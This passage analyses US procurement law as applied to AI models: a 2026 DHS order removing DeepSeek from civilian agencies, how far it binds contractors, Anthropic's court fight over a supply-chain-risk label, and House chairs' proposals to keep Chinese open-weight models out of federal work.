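DHS used the Act against DeepSeek in an order dated 24 July 2026, two days after Bessent's post about "PRC firms", but did not publish it until October. Civilian agencies must immediately stop buying DeepSeek's products and either remove those they have or ask for an exception. The order also covers third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the order at length. The order does not apply to national security systems, but a December 2025 law had already restricted DeepSeek on those used by intelligence agencies.

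Most of the risks DHS listed come from DeepSeek's own service. Its servers are in China, where the law gives the security services wide access to them, and an official using its app might send sensitive information there. These risks don't apply to a copy of R1 running on an American server. For such a copy, DHS gave only a more general warning that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

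A court might want better evidence than that if the government were blocking private property, but a buyer can be more cautious. An agency with several other models to choose from loses little by avoiding one it cannot fully inspect, and DHS allowed exceptions for agencies with a "compelling justification", such as a mission that depended on the software. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception. If the period ran from 24 July, it ended about a month before the public learned of the order.

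The phrase about third-party products could apply broadly. It plainly covers a service that runs R1 for a federal agency, and probably covers a product built on a fine-tuned version. It is less clear whether the order covers an American model that was trained on R1's answers but contains none of its weights, as Inkling was trained on Kimi's answers. Officials might be unable to tell that a model was trained this way. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party implementations as a major problem for tracking and notes that the order does not cover personal use or private computers.

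#### How far the order binds companies

Under the council's regulations (eCFR), removal orders do not require anyone outside the federal government to remove a product, except when an order applies to federal contractors and subcontractors. A standard contract clause creates that exception. It bars contractors from providing or using a prohibited product in carrying out a federal contract and requires them to keep checking the government's contracting website for new orders, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. The law firm was writing about an earlier order that kept products from Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, out of the intelligence agencies.

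A software company with one federal contract and a thousand private customers could therefore remove DeepSeek from its government work and keep it everywhere else. It may do so if the two are easy to separate, but a company that sells everyone the same product would probably find it simpler to switch models for all its customers.

The American company Anthropic has tested the legal limits on the government's freedom as a buyer. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). At a July hearing, the judge had said the government's position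 seemed at odds with the First Amendment. A separate case in Washington concerns another supply-chain power. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court there for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

DeepSeek would find it hard to bring a similar claim. As a foreign company, it has no free-speech rights in America for what it does abroad, and DHS acted on a recommendation about security risks, not after a public quarrel over how the government could use the product. An American supplier would have a better claim if officials excluded its DeepSeek-based product because the supplier had criticised them.

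#### The House chairs' proposals

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed using this purchasing power against Chinese models generally. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, published by The Record, describes their report. The chairs found that start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, were choosing these models because they were cheap, performed well and were easy to customise. They considered this a security risk and thought that companies would need years to remove the models. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want the United States to develop more open models of its own.

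The proposal on contracts needs little new law. DHS could issue more orders like the one on DeepSeek, though it would have to go through the council for each supplier or find another way to cover them all. Private companies own much of the country's sensitive infrastructure, including electricity, water and telecommunications systems, so the government is not the buyer and procurement orders would not cover it. The government would need a supply-chain rule under Executive Order 13873, with its problems of property and information, or a new statute.

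Congress could also make purchasing rules much stricter. Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act, passed in 2018, bars agencies from contracting with any company that uses Huawei's or ZTE's telecommunications equipment as an important part of its systems, even if the company never uses it for government work. A similar law on Chinese models would force the big American cloud companies, all of which sell to the government, to choose between K3 and their federal contracts, and they would almost certainly give up K3. The government would not have to prove that Moonshot owned anything. A start-up with no federal customers could keep using K3. A university might face restrictions, because section 889 also limits spending federal grant money on the banned equipment, and Congress could do the same with models.
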